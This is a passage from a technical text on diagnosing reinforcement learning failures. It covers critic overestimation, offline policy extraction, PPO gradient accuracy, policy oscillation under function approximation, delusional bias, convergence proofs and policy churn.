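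Making the critic more accurate avoids this trade-off. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested more than 60 variants of SAC on 14 simulated tasks. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than clipped double Q-learning and other methods designed to reduce it. Those methods often lowered performance in agents with normalised or periodically reset networks. The best kind of normalisation depended on the task. Layer normalisation was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did poorly on tasks with a robot arm.

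### Actors that improve too little

An actor can also choose poor actions when the critic is good. TD3's actor follows the critic's gradient, so it can stop at a local maximum with a much lower value than the best action. Jain and colleagues found such cases when they made certain ranges of actions unsafe for simulated robots, which splits the critic's value estimates into several peaks. A large network does not remove these peaks, because they come from the task's rewards.

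One remedy trains several actors and uses whichever action the critic rates highest. Each additional actor trains on a modified critic that raises every lower rating to that of the best action from the earlier actors. This flattens the lower peaks, so the new actor cannot get stuck on them. The method found optimal actions more often than other actor designs, but it relies on accurate ratings, because a more thorough search of an inaccurate critic also finds larger errors.

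Saturation is another possible cause. Many actors use tanh to keep each action between −1 and 1. At an input of 3, its slope is about 0.01, so almost none of the critic's gradient reaches the actor's weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking a histogram of the actions and the average inputs to tanh.

### Policy extraction in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Many offline methods train the critic first and then derive a policy from it, a step called policy extraction. These methods can serve as a frozen-critic test because different ways of extracting a policy can use the same critic.

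Researchers commonly blamed the critic when offline methods performed poorly. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation in 15,488 training runs, varying the amounts of data for the critic and the policy separately. It compared three extraction methods:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the actions in the dataset and gives each a weight of $\exp(\alpha(Q - V))$, so better actions count for more.
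- DDPG+BC follows the critic's gradient, as TD3's actor does, with an additional term that keeps actions close to the dataset.
- Sampling imitates the dataset without weights, draws several actions from the resulting policy, and takes the one that the critic rates highest.

The table shows some of the scores with critics trained by implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from actions in the dataset.

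| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| walking robot, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| running robot, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| four-legged robot in a large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| robot arm controlled from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. The extraction method often mattered more than the method for training the critic, but not in the large maze.

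Park and colleagues give several reasons for AWR's weakness. It can only average actions from the dataset, whereas following the critic's gradient can move the policy somewhat beyond them. Its exponential weights let a few examples dominate, since a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one of $e^2$. Because every weight is positive, AWR can also imitate bad actions.

The policies also had trouble with unfamiliar states. When training continued with new experience, their actions often moved closer to an expert's in the states the policies visited but stayed just as far away in the dataset's states. A frozen-critic test should therefore measure the shortfall in both kinds of state. Park and colleagues adjusted each action along the frozen critic's gradient just before the agent took it. This improved the results on many tasks, so those critics contained information that the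 policies had not used.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that extraction is a bottleneck but recommend a different method. They trained an actor only to imitate the dataset, froze it, and used a separately trained critic to select among its proposals. With an IQL critic, the average success rate across 30 tasks was 68 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when the actor was trained on the critic's values. With a different type of critic, the gain was only about 6 percentage points. Park and colleagues had usually obtained better results with gradients than with sampling, so the best method seems to depend on the actor, the critic and the task.

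Lin and colleagues also varied how many proposals the critic could choose from. The table gives percentage success rates on a task where a robot arm moves two cubes. The transitive critic learns distances to goals using the triangle inequality.

| Number of proposals | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL critic | 5 | 69 | 77 | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| transitive critic | 5 | 19 | 26 | 19 | 12 | 11 |

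Choosing at random among 32 proposals succeeded in only 7 per cent of attempts, so the improvement came from the critics' rankings. As the number of proposals rose above four, the success rate fell even though the critics gave the chosen actions increasingly high ratings. The researchers attribute the decline to unusual actions, which the critics overrate because the dataset contains few like them. A similar effect should occur even without unusual actions, as in the ten-action example, because the largest error grows with the number of candidates.

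On a puzzle task, the actor trained on the critic's values succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts. When the same critic chose between two actions proposed by this actor, the rate doubled to 64 per cent. The critic's values could already identify better actions, but the actor had not learned to choose them.

### Values and gradients in PPO

PPO needs a different version of the test because its critic estimates the values of states, not of individual actions. The experimenter can freeze both networks, collect a very large batch of data, and compare the gradient from that batch with the gradient from a normal-sized one. The cosine similarity of the two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

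Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, made this comparison on simulated robots for PPO and for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a related method that limits each policy change more strictly. They approximated the true gradient with ten million state–action pairs, while standard implementations use about 2,000. The similarity was low, sometimes zero or negative, and it fell as training progressed and as tasks got harder, but the agents kept improving.

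Averaging over many updates may explain why. If each estimate has a similarity of 0.1 to the true gradient and the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates has a similarity of about 0.7. This holds only if the true gradient changes little during those updates.

The critics fitted their training targets well, but on a walking robot their estimates differed from the true values by about 50 per cent. A more accurate value function would have made the gradients much less noisy. The critics were still useful, because agents without one obtained little more than a tenth of the reward.

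Ilyas and colleagues also found that, later in training, updates that improved the training objective often reduced the actual reward. With far more data, the objective and the reward agreed much better for TRPO, but PPO's update direction still led to lower reward. If noisy estimates were the only problem, as the gradient-ascent description implies, the extra data should have corrected the mismatch for PPO as well.

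*Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) later applied the same method to PPO with different action representations, and found that more accurate gradients did not necessarily lead to better learning. The actor's gradients were also much less accurate than the critic's. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023) compared standard PPO with a version that searches for a better value network, and found significant differences between their gradient estimates. An inaccurate actor gradient can therefore come from the critic, and repeating the measurement with observed returns instead of the critic's estimates can help identify the source.

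## Checking whether the two steps cycle or settle on a bad policy

An algorithm can fail even when its critic is exactly right in every state the current policy visits and its actor always takes the highest-rated action. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) constructed three small problems in which this happens. The order of the rewards determines whether training cycles between a good and a bad policy, settles on either one depending on where it starts, or always ends with the bad one.

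### A cycle without evaluation error on visited states

Each episode starts in state A, where the agent makes its only choice, to go left or right. The left path runs through B and D, the right path through C and E, and then the episode ends. Leaving A gives no reward, and there is no discounting. On the left, leaving B gives −1 and leaving D gives +1, a total of 0. On the right, leaving C gives −1 and leaving E gives +3, a total of 2, so the agent should go right.

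The true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. The critic has one parameter for A, a second parameter $x$ that B and E share, and a third parameter $y$ that C and D share. In each round it minimises the squared error, weighting every state by how often the current policy visits it. If the agent goes right with probability $\rho$, the best fit is

$$x = (1-\rho)\cdot 0 + \rho \cdot 3 = 3\rho, \qquad y = (1-\rho)\cdot 1 + \rho \cdot 2 = 1+\rho$$

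The greedy step in A compares $x$, the estimate for going left to B, with $y$, the estimate for going right to C.

If the agent always goes left, the fit is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, the true values of B and D. But $y$ is also the estimate for C, so going right looks better, and the policy switches. Now $\rho = 1$, and the new fit is $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the true values of E and C. Since $x$ is also the estimate for B, going left looks better, and the policy switches back. The return alternates between 0 and 2 forever, while the evaluation error on the visited states is zero in every round.

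Exploration does not end the cycle. If a tenth of the agent's actions are random, $\rho$ alternates between 0.05 and 0.95. The estimates are 0.15 and 1.05 in one round and 2.85 and 1.95 in the next, so the action the policy rarely takes still looks better each time.

### The same paths with other rewards

Reordering the rewards along a path leaves their total the same but produces different failures. The table gives the rewards for the second and third steps, and the estimates $(x, y)$ after evaluating each of the two deterministic policies.

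| Left path | Right path | x | y | After always going left | After always going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | −1, +3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ | (0, 1) | (3, 2) | endless cycle |
| +1, −1 | +3, −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | (0, −1) | (−1, 2) | both policies are stable |
| +1, −1 | −1, +3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | (0, −1) | (3, 2) | always ends on the left |

In the second problem, a policy that starts with $\rho$ at or below 1/4 goes left after one round and stays there. Any other starting policy ends on the right.

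In the third problem, going left looks better by 1 for every value of $\rho$. Even an agent that starts with the optimal policy abandons it in the first round, although the critic evaluates that policy without error. The loss can be arbitrarily large, because if leaving E gives $R + 1$ instead of 3, the right path is worth $R$ but $x - y$ is still 1.

All three failures have the same cause. Evaluation fits the values of states that the current policy visits, but improvement also depends on the estimates for states that alternative actions lead to. With shared parameters, the values of unrelated states can determine those estimates. The critic here learns the exact returns of the current policy from the states that policy visits, so neither bootstrapping nor off-policy data causes the failures.

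REINFORCE avoids the problem because it weights each action by the return that followed it. In all three problems, going right earns more, so the actor becomes more likely to go right. Learning can be slow or stop at a local optimum, but the best policy the actor can represent is always a fixed point. Mark Pendrith and Michael McGarity found in 1998 that this guarantee fails if a bootstrapped critic supplies the values. Young and Sutton show that it also fails with a critic trained on complete returns if the actor compares actions using the critic's estimates one step ahead.

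Raising PPO's parameter $\lambda$ to 1 is a simple way to test whether the critic's estimates for the next states cause a cycle, because the critic is then only a baseline. If the cycle disappears, those estimates are a likely cause. A persistent cycle is harder to interpret, because raising $\lambda$ also makes the gradients noisier.

### Bootstrapping and neural networks

Bootstrapping doesn't change which policies the loop can settle on in these problems. Young and Sutton prove this for linear critics that can fit the values of every deterministic policy exactly on the states that policy visits. They also ran three learning algorithms 30 times on each problem: Q-learning, an actor-critic method trained on complete returns, and another trained on bootstrapped targets.

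In the first problem, Q-learning oscillated, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right. This matches the formulas, since $x$ and $y$ are equal at $\rho = 1/2$, where the agent earns 1 on average. In the second problem, all three algorithms reached both outcomes, and a few runs with the bootstrapped critic seemed to reach neither. In the third, all three consistently ended with the worse policy. Q-learning first moved toward the better policy, but its return dropped suddenly as its estimates became more accurate, so a return that falls while the evaluation error shrinks is a warning sign.

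For DQN, the researchers gave each state its own range of input values instead of an explicitly shared parameter. A network with two hidden units could fit the right path exactly only if it gave B the same value as E, and could fit the left path exactly only if it gave C the same value as D. A network with four hidden units could separate all of these states.

| Problem | Four hidden units | Two hidden units |
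|---|---|---|
| cycle | good policy | persistent oscillation and lower returns |
| two stable policies | good policy | many runs first approached the worse policy, but all eventually reached the better one |
| convergence to the worse policy | good policy, but very slowly | 23 of 30 runs ended with the worse policy, 7 oscillated |

The larger network solved all three problems, so these experiments demonstrate the failure only for networks that are too small. Young and Sutton acknowledge that agents are often large compared with common benchmarks. For example, an Atari game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while an agent's network can exceed 4,000 kilobytes. They expect the problem to matter more in environments too complex for any network to represent fully. Large networks could also be affected, because training never fits their values perfectly.

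### Training a critic on each policy

Testing only one checkpoint can miss this failure. In the cycling problem, the frozen-critic test succeeds while the agent goes left, because switching to the right actually gains 2. The test fails while the agent goes right, because switching to the left has a predicted gain of 1 but actually loses 2.

A better test uses two saved policies that earn different returns, such as policies from the high and low phases of an oscillation, or the final policy and a better one from earlier in training. Each policy stays frozen and collects its own data, and a separate copy of the critic trains on each dataset until its estimates settle. The experimenter then records which action each critic rates higher in states where the two policies choose different actions.

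| Critic trained on the better policy favours | Critic trained on the worse policy favours | Expected behaviour of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| the worse policy's action | the better policy's action | cycling |
| the better policy's action | the worse policy's action | settling on either, depending on the start |
| the worse policy's action | the worse policy's action | convergence to the worse policy |
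| the better policy's action | the better policy's action | convergence to the better policy |

If the run failed despite the last result, something else caused the failure. In a large problem the answer can differ from state to state, so the experimenter should report how often each combination occurs.

The sign to look for is a critic that is accurate on the states its own policy visits but ranks the alternative wrongly. If the critic is inaccurate on those states, it has an ordinary evaluation problem. If a larger network corrects the ranking in a repeat of the test, shared parameters are the likely cause.

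### Regions with the same greedy policy

Researchers have known about such cycles since the 1990s. Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that Sarsa can oscillate indefinitely with a linear model. Sarsa is a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next, so it evaluates the current policy, including its exploration. In 2001 Gordon proved that Sarsa's weights stay within a bounded region, but not that the policies in this region are good. Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2000 that approximate value iteration can also oscillate and may have no fixed point.

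*Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2010) explains the cycles by dividing the space of the critic's weights into regions. All weights in a region have the same greedy policy. Evaluating a policy produces one point in this space, and the region containing that point determines the next policy. Policy iteration settles only if it reaches a policy whose point lies in that policy's own region. Only optimal policies meet this condition when exact values are stored in a table, but with function approximation there may be no policy that meets it. In that case, policy iteration must eventually cycle, because the number of deterministic policies is finite.

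In Young and Sutton's problems, the line $x = y$ separates the two regions. In the cycling problem, each policy's point lies on the other policy's side of the line. When both policies are stable, each point lies on its own policy's side. In the third problem, both points lie on the side where going left is greedy.

A cycle can also occur when both policies visit every state. Bertsekas gives an example with two states whose estimated values are $w$ and $2w$. In the first state, the agent can move to the second for no reward or try to stay. The second state always leads back to the first without reward. Suppose that trying to stay succeeds with probability 0.9 and then earns a reward of 1, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that always moves earns nothing, so evaluation correctly gives $w = 0$, and trying to stay looks better. Evaluating the new policy with TD gives $w \approx 3.9$. The estimated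 value of the second state is then 7.8, twice that of the first, so moving there looks better again. As the policy changes back and forth, the true value of the first state alternates between 0 and about 8.3.

Bertsekas suspected that oscillation also explained poor results on Tetris. With a standard set of 22 features, policy iteration using TD methods averaged a few thousand points. Random search over the weights of the same features reached 600,000 to 900,000, so the features did not explain the low scores. However, a policy gradient method and a linear programming method also averaged only a few thousand, which suggests that greedy switching was not the only cause. Paul Wagner later reported evidence against a link between oscillation and the Tetris results. His *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (2011) treats many greedy methods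 as an extreme case of policy gradient methods with a critic, and derives an algorithm that interpolates between the two.

### Chattering and differential inclusions

When an algorithm changes its weights a little at a time, the weights can converge while the policy keeps switching, which is called chattering. In the cycling problem, an agent that goes left trains $x$ toward 0 and $y$ toward 1, which moves the weights toward the line $x = y$. Once they cross it, the agent goes right and trains $x$ toward 3 and $y$ toward 2, which moves the weights back toward the line. If both weights have the same step size and it shrinks over time, they converge to $x = y = 1.5$, but the agent keeps alternating between left and right.

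Richard Sutton described linear Sarsa as chattering near a good policy and listed this as an open theoretical problem. An ordinary differential equation can't describe the chattering because it allows only one direction of movement at each point, and here the direction jumps at the line where the agent switches between left and right. At (1.5, 1.5), the direction is (−1.5, −0.5) if the agent goes left and (1.5, 0.5) if it goes right. Neither is zero, so the equation has no resting point there.

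A differential inclusion allows a set of directions at each point:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} \in h(\theta)$$

*Does DQN Learn?* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) uses this tool to analyse a linear version of DQN with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, a target network and an idealised replay buffer. Inside a region, $h(\theta)$ contains only the average update under that region's policy, which is a linear function of the weights. On a boundary, it contains every weighted average of the updates in the neighbouring regions. At (1.5, 1.5) in the cycling problem, the equally weighted average of the two updates is zero, so the inclusion correctly predicts that the weights stop there.

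Their main theorem is that if the weights remain bounded, they converge to a set in which some solution of the inclusion can remain forever. The set may be a single point inside a region, a point on a boundary where the policy chatters, or a larger cycle. The proof assumes linearly independent features, suitably shrinking step sizes, exploration that keeps reaching every state, and a target network that updates faster than the main weights.

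The inclusion does not depend on the replay buffer's length, the target network's refresh rate or the step sizes. Changing these settings within the theorem's assumptions may affect where a particular run ends, but not the list of possible endings, so tuning them can't remove a bad resting point. When a table stores the values, the same analysis gives only one possible ending, the optimal values.

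Gopalan and Thoppe ran linear DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. The features could represent the optimal values exactly, and all runs started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a worse one, and the third eventually alternated between two suboptimal policies.

They also trained the ordinary neural version of DQN on randomly generated problems with 10 states and 10 actions. More than half of the runs ended with a worse policy than they began with, and about a fifth with a much worse one. The theorem does not cover these networks, and random problems have little structure that a network can use to generalise, so the result is weak evidence about failure rates on games or robots.

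### Delusional bias

A limited model can also make some policies impossible to obtain as the greedy policy, whatever the weights. Q-learning ignores this restriction because its target takes the maximum over actions in each state separately. The resulting error, which Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) call delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, occurs when a target depends on a combination of actions that no single policy in the restricted class can take.

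They illustrate it with four states in a row, where the agent starts in the first and can continue or stop. Continuing through all four earns 2 at the end. Stopping in the first state earns 0.3 immediately, ends the episode with probability 0.9, and otherwise moves the agent to the fourth. Stopping anywhere else earns nothing. The linear model has two weights:

| State | Estimate for continuing | Estimate for stopping |
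|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8θ₁ | θ₂ |
| 2 | 0.8θ₁ | 0 |
| 3 | −θ₁ | 0 |
| 4 | −θ₁ | θ₂ |

A greedy agent continues in state 2 only if $\theta_1$ is positive, and in state 3 only if it is negative. No greedy policy can do both, so none can earn the return of 2. The best available policy stops in state 1 and continues if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

When half of its actions are random, Q-learning instead converges to $\theta_1 \approx -0.235$ and $\theta_2 \approx 0.279$, where the agent stops in both states and earns 0.3. The problem comes from the update for continuing in state 2. Its target relies on the agent continuing in state 3, which has an estimate of 0.235. Moving the state 2 estimate toward that target raises $\theta_1$, which lowers the estimates for continuing in states 3 and 4, so the agent gives up the reward of 2 in state 4. When the researchers excluded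 updates that rely on incompatible actions, Q-learning found the best available policy.

Delusional bias differs from the overestimation that double Q-learning addresses because it occurs without any noise. It also differs from the failure in Young and Sutton's problems, where both policies are available and no bootstrapping is necessary.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose an algorithm that stores several possible values for each action, along with the choices each value depends on. When a backup combines values that depend on incompatible choices, the algorithm discards the combination. They prove that it finds the best policy in the class when it stores values in a table and only the policies are restricted. It runs in polynomial time for linear greedy policies. Larger problems need approximations because the number of stored alternatives can grow quickly.

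Delusional bias can also make a discount factor look better than it is. Lu and colleagues give an example in which training with $\gamma = 0$ yields a better policy than training with $\gamma = 1$, even when the score counts all rewards equally. So if a run improves after the experimenter lowers the discount factor, the cause may be delusional bias rather than accumulated error.

### Conditions under which the loop converges

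A smoother improvement step can stop a cycle. Theodore Perkins and Doina Precup proved in 2003 that policy iteration with a linear critic converges to a single solution from any starting policy if every action keeps some minimum probability and a small change in the action values causes only a small change in the policy.

A softmax policy, the softened greedy policy that SAC aims for, illustrates how smooth the step has to be. With temperature $T$, the new probability of going right in the cycling problem is

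$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(2\rho - 1)/T}}$$

A change in $\rho$ changes the next $\rho$ by at most $1/(2T)$ times as much, so $\rho$ always converges when the temperature is above 0.5. When $T = 1$ and the policy starts on the left, $\rho$ goes through 0.73, 0.39, 0.56 and 0.47 as it approaches 0.5. When $T = 0.1$, the policy still switches between almost always choosing right and almost always choosing left.

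The loop can converge to a bad policy. In the third problem, $T = 1$ leads to $\rho = 0.27$ from any start, with a return of 0.54, while choosing at random would return 1. Conservative updates, which limit the policy change in each round, have the same weakness here because every small step still favours going left.

Another way to stop a cycle is to keep the critic's weighting of states fixed. In his later survey, Bertsekas traces the oscillations of TD-based policy iteration to a loss of monotonicity. In an exact backup, raising the estimates of some states never lowers the result for others, but fitting a linear model to the targets can lower it. Aggregation, which assigns one value to each group of states, avoids this problem and guarantees that the policy converges. Young and Sutton also group states, but their weights within each group change with the policy.

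With fixed equal weights and bootstrapped targets, the first problem has the solution $x = 4/3$ and $y = 2/3$. The cycle stops, but the agent settles on the left path, which has a return of 0.

Recent proofs guarantee that actor-critic methods converge to the optimal policy, but under assumptions that exclude these examples. *Convergence of an Actor-Critic Gradient Flow for Entropy Regularised MDPs* (Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch, 2025) studies a method with separate timescales, where the critic learns much faster than the actor. The proof assumes a linear critic that can represent the values of every policy in all states, which Young and Sutton's critic cannot do. It also assumes that the training data covers all of the critic's features.

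The objective includes a bonus for randomness, as in SAC. If the critic's speed relative to the actor grows exponentially, the gap between the best policy found so far and the optimum for this objective shrinks exponentially. The analysis is limited to learning in continuous time with exact averages instead of samples.

*Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) proves convergence without separate timescales. The actor and critic update together at every step, with step sizes that shrink at the same rate. The proof applies when a table stores the values and a fixed policy that tries every action collects the data. It also requires an environment where at least one policy can keep moving between all states.

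The proof tracks the policy's loss $v$ and the critic's error $w$. Leaving out noise and other small terms, each update satisfies inequalities of the form

$$v_{\text{new}} \le (1-a)\,v + c\,w, \qquad w_{\text{new}} \le (1-b)\,w + d\,v$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the two errors shrink on their own, and $c$ and $d$ measure how strongly each feeds the other. Adding the inequalities gives

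$$v_{\text{new}} + w_{\text{new}} \le (1 - a + d)\,v + (1 - b + c)\,w$$

so the total shrinks if $d < a$ and $c < b$. To meet these conditions, the actor's step size has to be smaller than the critic's by at least some constant factor, which depends on the problem.

Halving the target error takes about four times as many samples, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. The full bound is far too large to be useful for planning an experiment. For the more efficient of the two critics in the proof, it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{14}$, which is $10^{28}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Hamza and Chen expect that a better analysis could reduce it.

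| Result | Critic | Improvement step | Separate timescales | Covers neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins and Precup | linear | smooth, with some probability for every action | no, full evaluation in each round | no |
| Zorba and colleagues | linear, exact for every policy | gradual, with a randomness bonus | yes | no |
| Hamza and Chen | table | partial step toward a greedy or softened policy | no | no |

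Zorba and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of an actor-critic method with a very wide neural critic and separate timescales. They say it needed a restarting mechanism to keep learning stable and did not establish convergence to the optimal policy.

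## Measuring how each update changes predictions for other states

None of these proofs fully covers an ordinary neural network, where training on one batch of states also changes the outputs for other states, an effect called churn. Churn can change which action a critic rates highest, or which action an actor takes, in states outside the batch. It occurs in DQN, TD3, SAC and PPO, in successful runs as well as failed ones, so finding churn in a failed run does not by itself explain the failure.

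### Comparing outputs before and after an update

To measure churn, the experimenter copies the network, performs one ordinary update, and compares the two versions on a reference batch, a set of stored states that the update did not use. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the average difference

$$C = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|} \sum_{\bar x \in B_{\text{ref}}} d\big(f_{\theta'}(\bar x),\, f_\theta(\bar x)\big)$$

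where $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference batch, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the update, and $d$ is a distance that suits the output. For a critic, $d$ can be the absolute difference between two values. For a stochastic actor, it can be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a greedy policy, $d$ is 1 if the chosen action changes and 0 if it stays the same, so $C$ is the share of states in which the greedy action changes.

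The measurement takes little compute because it needs no gradients and no new episodes. If the true share is 10 per cent, a reference batch of 2,048 independent states estimates it with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. DQN already stores an earlier copy of its network, the target network. One update after DQN copies its weights to the target network, the two networks differ by exactly that update.

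The distance the weights move is a poor measure of how much a policy's outputs change. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) measures updates to a pretrained robot policy by how much its actions change on a fixed set of states. Random changes to the weights had to be about a hundred times larger than changes along the critic's gradient to shift the actions by the same amount. Large shifts in the actions sharply reduced the robot's success rate. Shifts caused by following the critic's gradient did more damage than random shifts of the same size, so the size of the output change doesn't fully measure the harm either.

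### The first-order formula

A short calculation relates churn to the network's gradients. Suppose the network trains on a single input $x$, and let $\delta$ be the training error, the target minus the current estimate. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$. For a small step, the output at another input $\bar x$ changes by its own gradient times this change in the weights:

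$$f_{\theta'}(\bar x) - f_\theta(\bar x) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\bar x)^\top \Delta\theta \;=\; \alpha\, k(\bar x, x)\,\delta, \qquad k(\bar x, x) = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(\bar x)^\top \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$$

Churn at $\bar x$ is the product of the step size, the training error and the similarity of the two gradients. For a larger batch, the right-hand side is an average over the training inputs. The similarity $k$ is an entry of the matrix $K$ that Achiam and colleagues used to analyse when Q-learning diverges. When values are stored in a table, $k$ is zero for any two different entries, so there is no churn.

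In the example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, the estimates for two states are $w$ and $2w$. Their gradients are 1 and 2, so $k = 2$. With $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the training error at the first state is $1.8 - 1 = 0.8$. An update at that state with step size 0.1 raises the first estimate by 0.08 and the second by 0.16, so the churn is twice the intended change.

A small change in value can reverse the order of two actions whose values are close, so churn in the greedy policy depends on the action gaps as well as on the churn in the values.

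TD3's actor follows a similar formula, but $k$ uses the gradients of the actor's output, and the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action replaces $\delta$. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) derives another version for language models, where a reward term replaces the training error.

The formula becomes inaccurate for large steps. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient, so only the version with the actual change $\Delta\theta$ applies to them. Over many updates, $k$ changes too. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) studies infinitely wide networks, for which $k$ stays constant even as the batches change. The order and choice of batches still affect the final outputs of these networks. The paper also extends the analysis to moving bootstrapped targets.

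### Churn rates in Atari agents

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured the share of states in which a single update changes the greedy action. Across 15 Atari games, the average was about 9 per cent for Double DQN and 6 per cent for R2D2, a distributed agent with a recurrent network. The two agents differ in their network, optimiser, replay method, return length and batch size, so none of these choices seems critical to the effect. In a set of 3D environments, the rate for R2D2 was about 20 per cent.

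More than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, estimated how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10 per cent of states. Their median estimate was 1,000, and the estimates ranged from one to a million. The measured number is about one. Over the ten million updates of a full DQN run, the greedy action in an average state therefore changes about a million times.

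Most of these changes cannot be improvements. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5 per cent of states per update after the agent's score had stopped rising. With R2D2, the share of states where the current policy differed from an earlier one grew quickly at first but usually levelled off at 20 to 60 per cent. The policy differed only slightly more after 100 updates than after 20. This is consistent with the greedy action repeatedly switching in some states while staying the same in others.

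By comparison, tabular value iteration on small problems changes the greedy action in an average state at most about once in total. A network learning to recognise handwritten digits changes its answer for an average image about ten times over 1,000 to 10,000 updates, so an average update changes the answer for about 0.1 to 1 per cent of images.

### Ablations of fixed data, fixed targets and network depth

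To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues trained Double DQN normally on five games for 50 million frames, then changed one part of the training and kept measuring churn.

| Change after 50 million frames | Churn |
|---|---|
| data from a frozen copy of the policy | stays high |
| the same data, with observed returns as targets | stays high |
| only the network's last layer continues to train | drops sharply |

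Freezing the policy rules out shifting data as the main cause, and training on observed returns (Monte Carlo targets) rules out bootstrapping. When only the last layer trains, the critic is a linear model with fixed features. Churn increased again when two to four layers were trained, with the largest jump between one layer and more than one.

Some Atari games have several actions with the same effect, and switching between these would be harmless, but most of the observed switches were not of this kind. Even with three copies of every action, the agent switched between actions that were not copies of each other. Small gaps between action values do contribute to churn. Advantage learning, which widens the gaps by lowering the values of worse actions, reduced churn substantially.

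The researchers compared methods ranging from exact value iteration to a small version of DQN on Catch, a toy game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. Function approximation was the factor most strongly associated with churn. Late in training, the remaining churn occurred mostly in states where the choice of action made no difference. Reporting churn separately for states with large action gaps is therefore useful, because changing the action in those states is more likely to reduce reward.

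Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn probably needs both a nonlinear network whose updates affect all states and noisy training, for example with small batches or large step sizes. The ablations support the role of the network more directly than that of noise. Policy oscillation is an unlikely explanation because it arises when a network is too small to represent the values, but deeper networks churned more.

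Churn stayed high even when a frozen policy collected the data and the targets were observed returns, which reduces training to regression on a fixed dataset. A high churn rate is therefore not evidence that policy evaluation and policy improvement are disturbing each other, and slowing the policy down won't necessarily remove it. The loop can still make churn more harmful, because an accidental change to a state's value may alter the actor or become part of another state's target before later training on that state can correct it.

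### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth describe how churn passes from the critic to the actor and back. Value churn changes the slope that an actor such as TD3's follows:

$$\text{change in slope at } \bar s \;=\; \nabla_a\big(\text{value churn at } (\bar s, a)\big)$$

Suppose the actor chooses the action 0 in some state, and the critic's slope with respect to the action is 0.1 there, so the actor should increase the action. An update on other states then adds $-0.3a$ to the critic's estimates in this state. The estimated value of the current action does not change, because $a = 0$, but the slope becomes −0.2, so the actor's next update in this state moves the action in the wrong direction. Measuring only the value of the current action would not detect this problem.

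Policy churn affects the critic through the target $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$. If an update on other states changes the action in $s'$, the value in the target changes by approximately

$$\nabla_a Q(s', a)^\top \big(\pi_{\text{new}}(s') - \pi_{\text{old}}(s')\big)$$

For example, if the action changes by 0.05 and the critic's slope is 2, the target changes by 0.099 at $\gamma = 0.99$, even though the reward and the critic's weights have not changed. The critic then trains toward the new target, which causes more value churn. Tang and Berseth call this cycle the chain effect.

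The derivation identifies the terms through which churn biases the next update, but it does not prove that the biases grow. In TD3 and SAC, the difference between the current networks and earlier copies increased with the number of updates between them and then levelled off. The researchers suspect that the target network limits this difference.

Churn can also be useful. Tang and Berseth found that policy churn tended to increase the critic's value estimates for the actor's actions in states outside the batch. Generalisation is supposed to improve the policy in states it wasn't just trained on, but whether real returns also improve depends on the critic's accuracy.

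### How churn breaks PPO's limit

PPO's clipping is meant to keep the probability of an action close to its original value, but it acts only on the states in the current mini-batch. Updates on other mini-batches can change the same probability without any check. If $\rho$ is the ratio before such an update, the new ratio is

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho \times \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(\bar a|\bar s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(\bar a|\bar s)}$$

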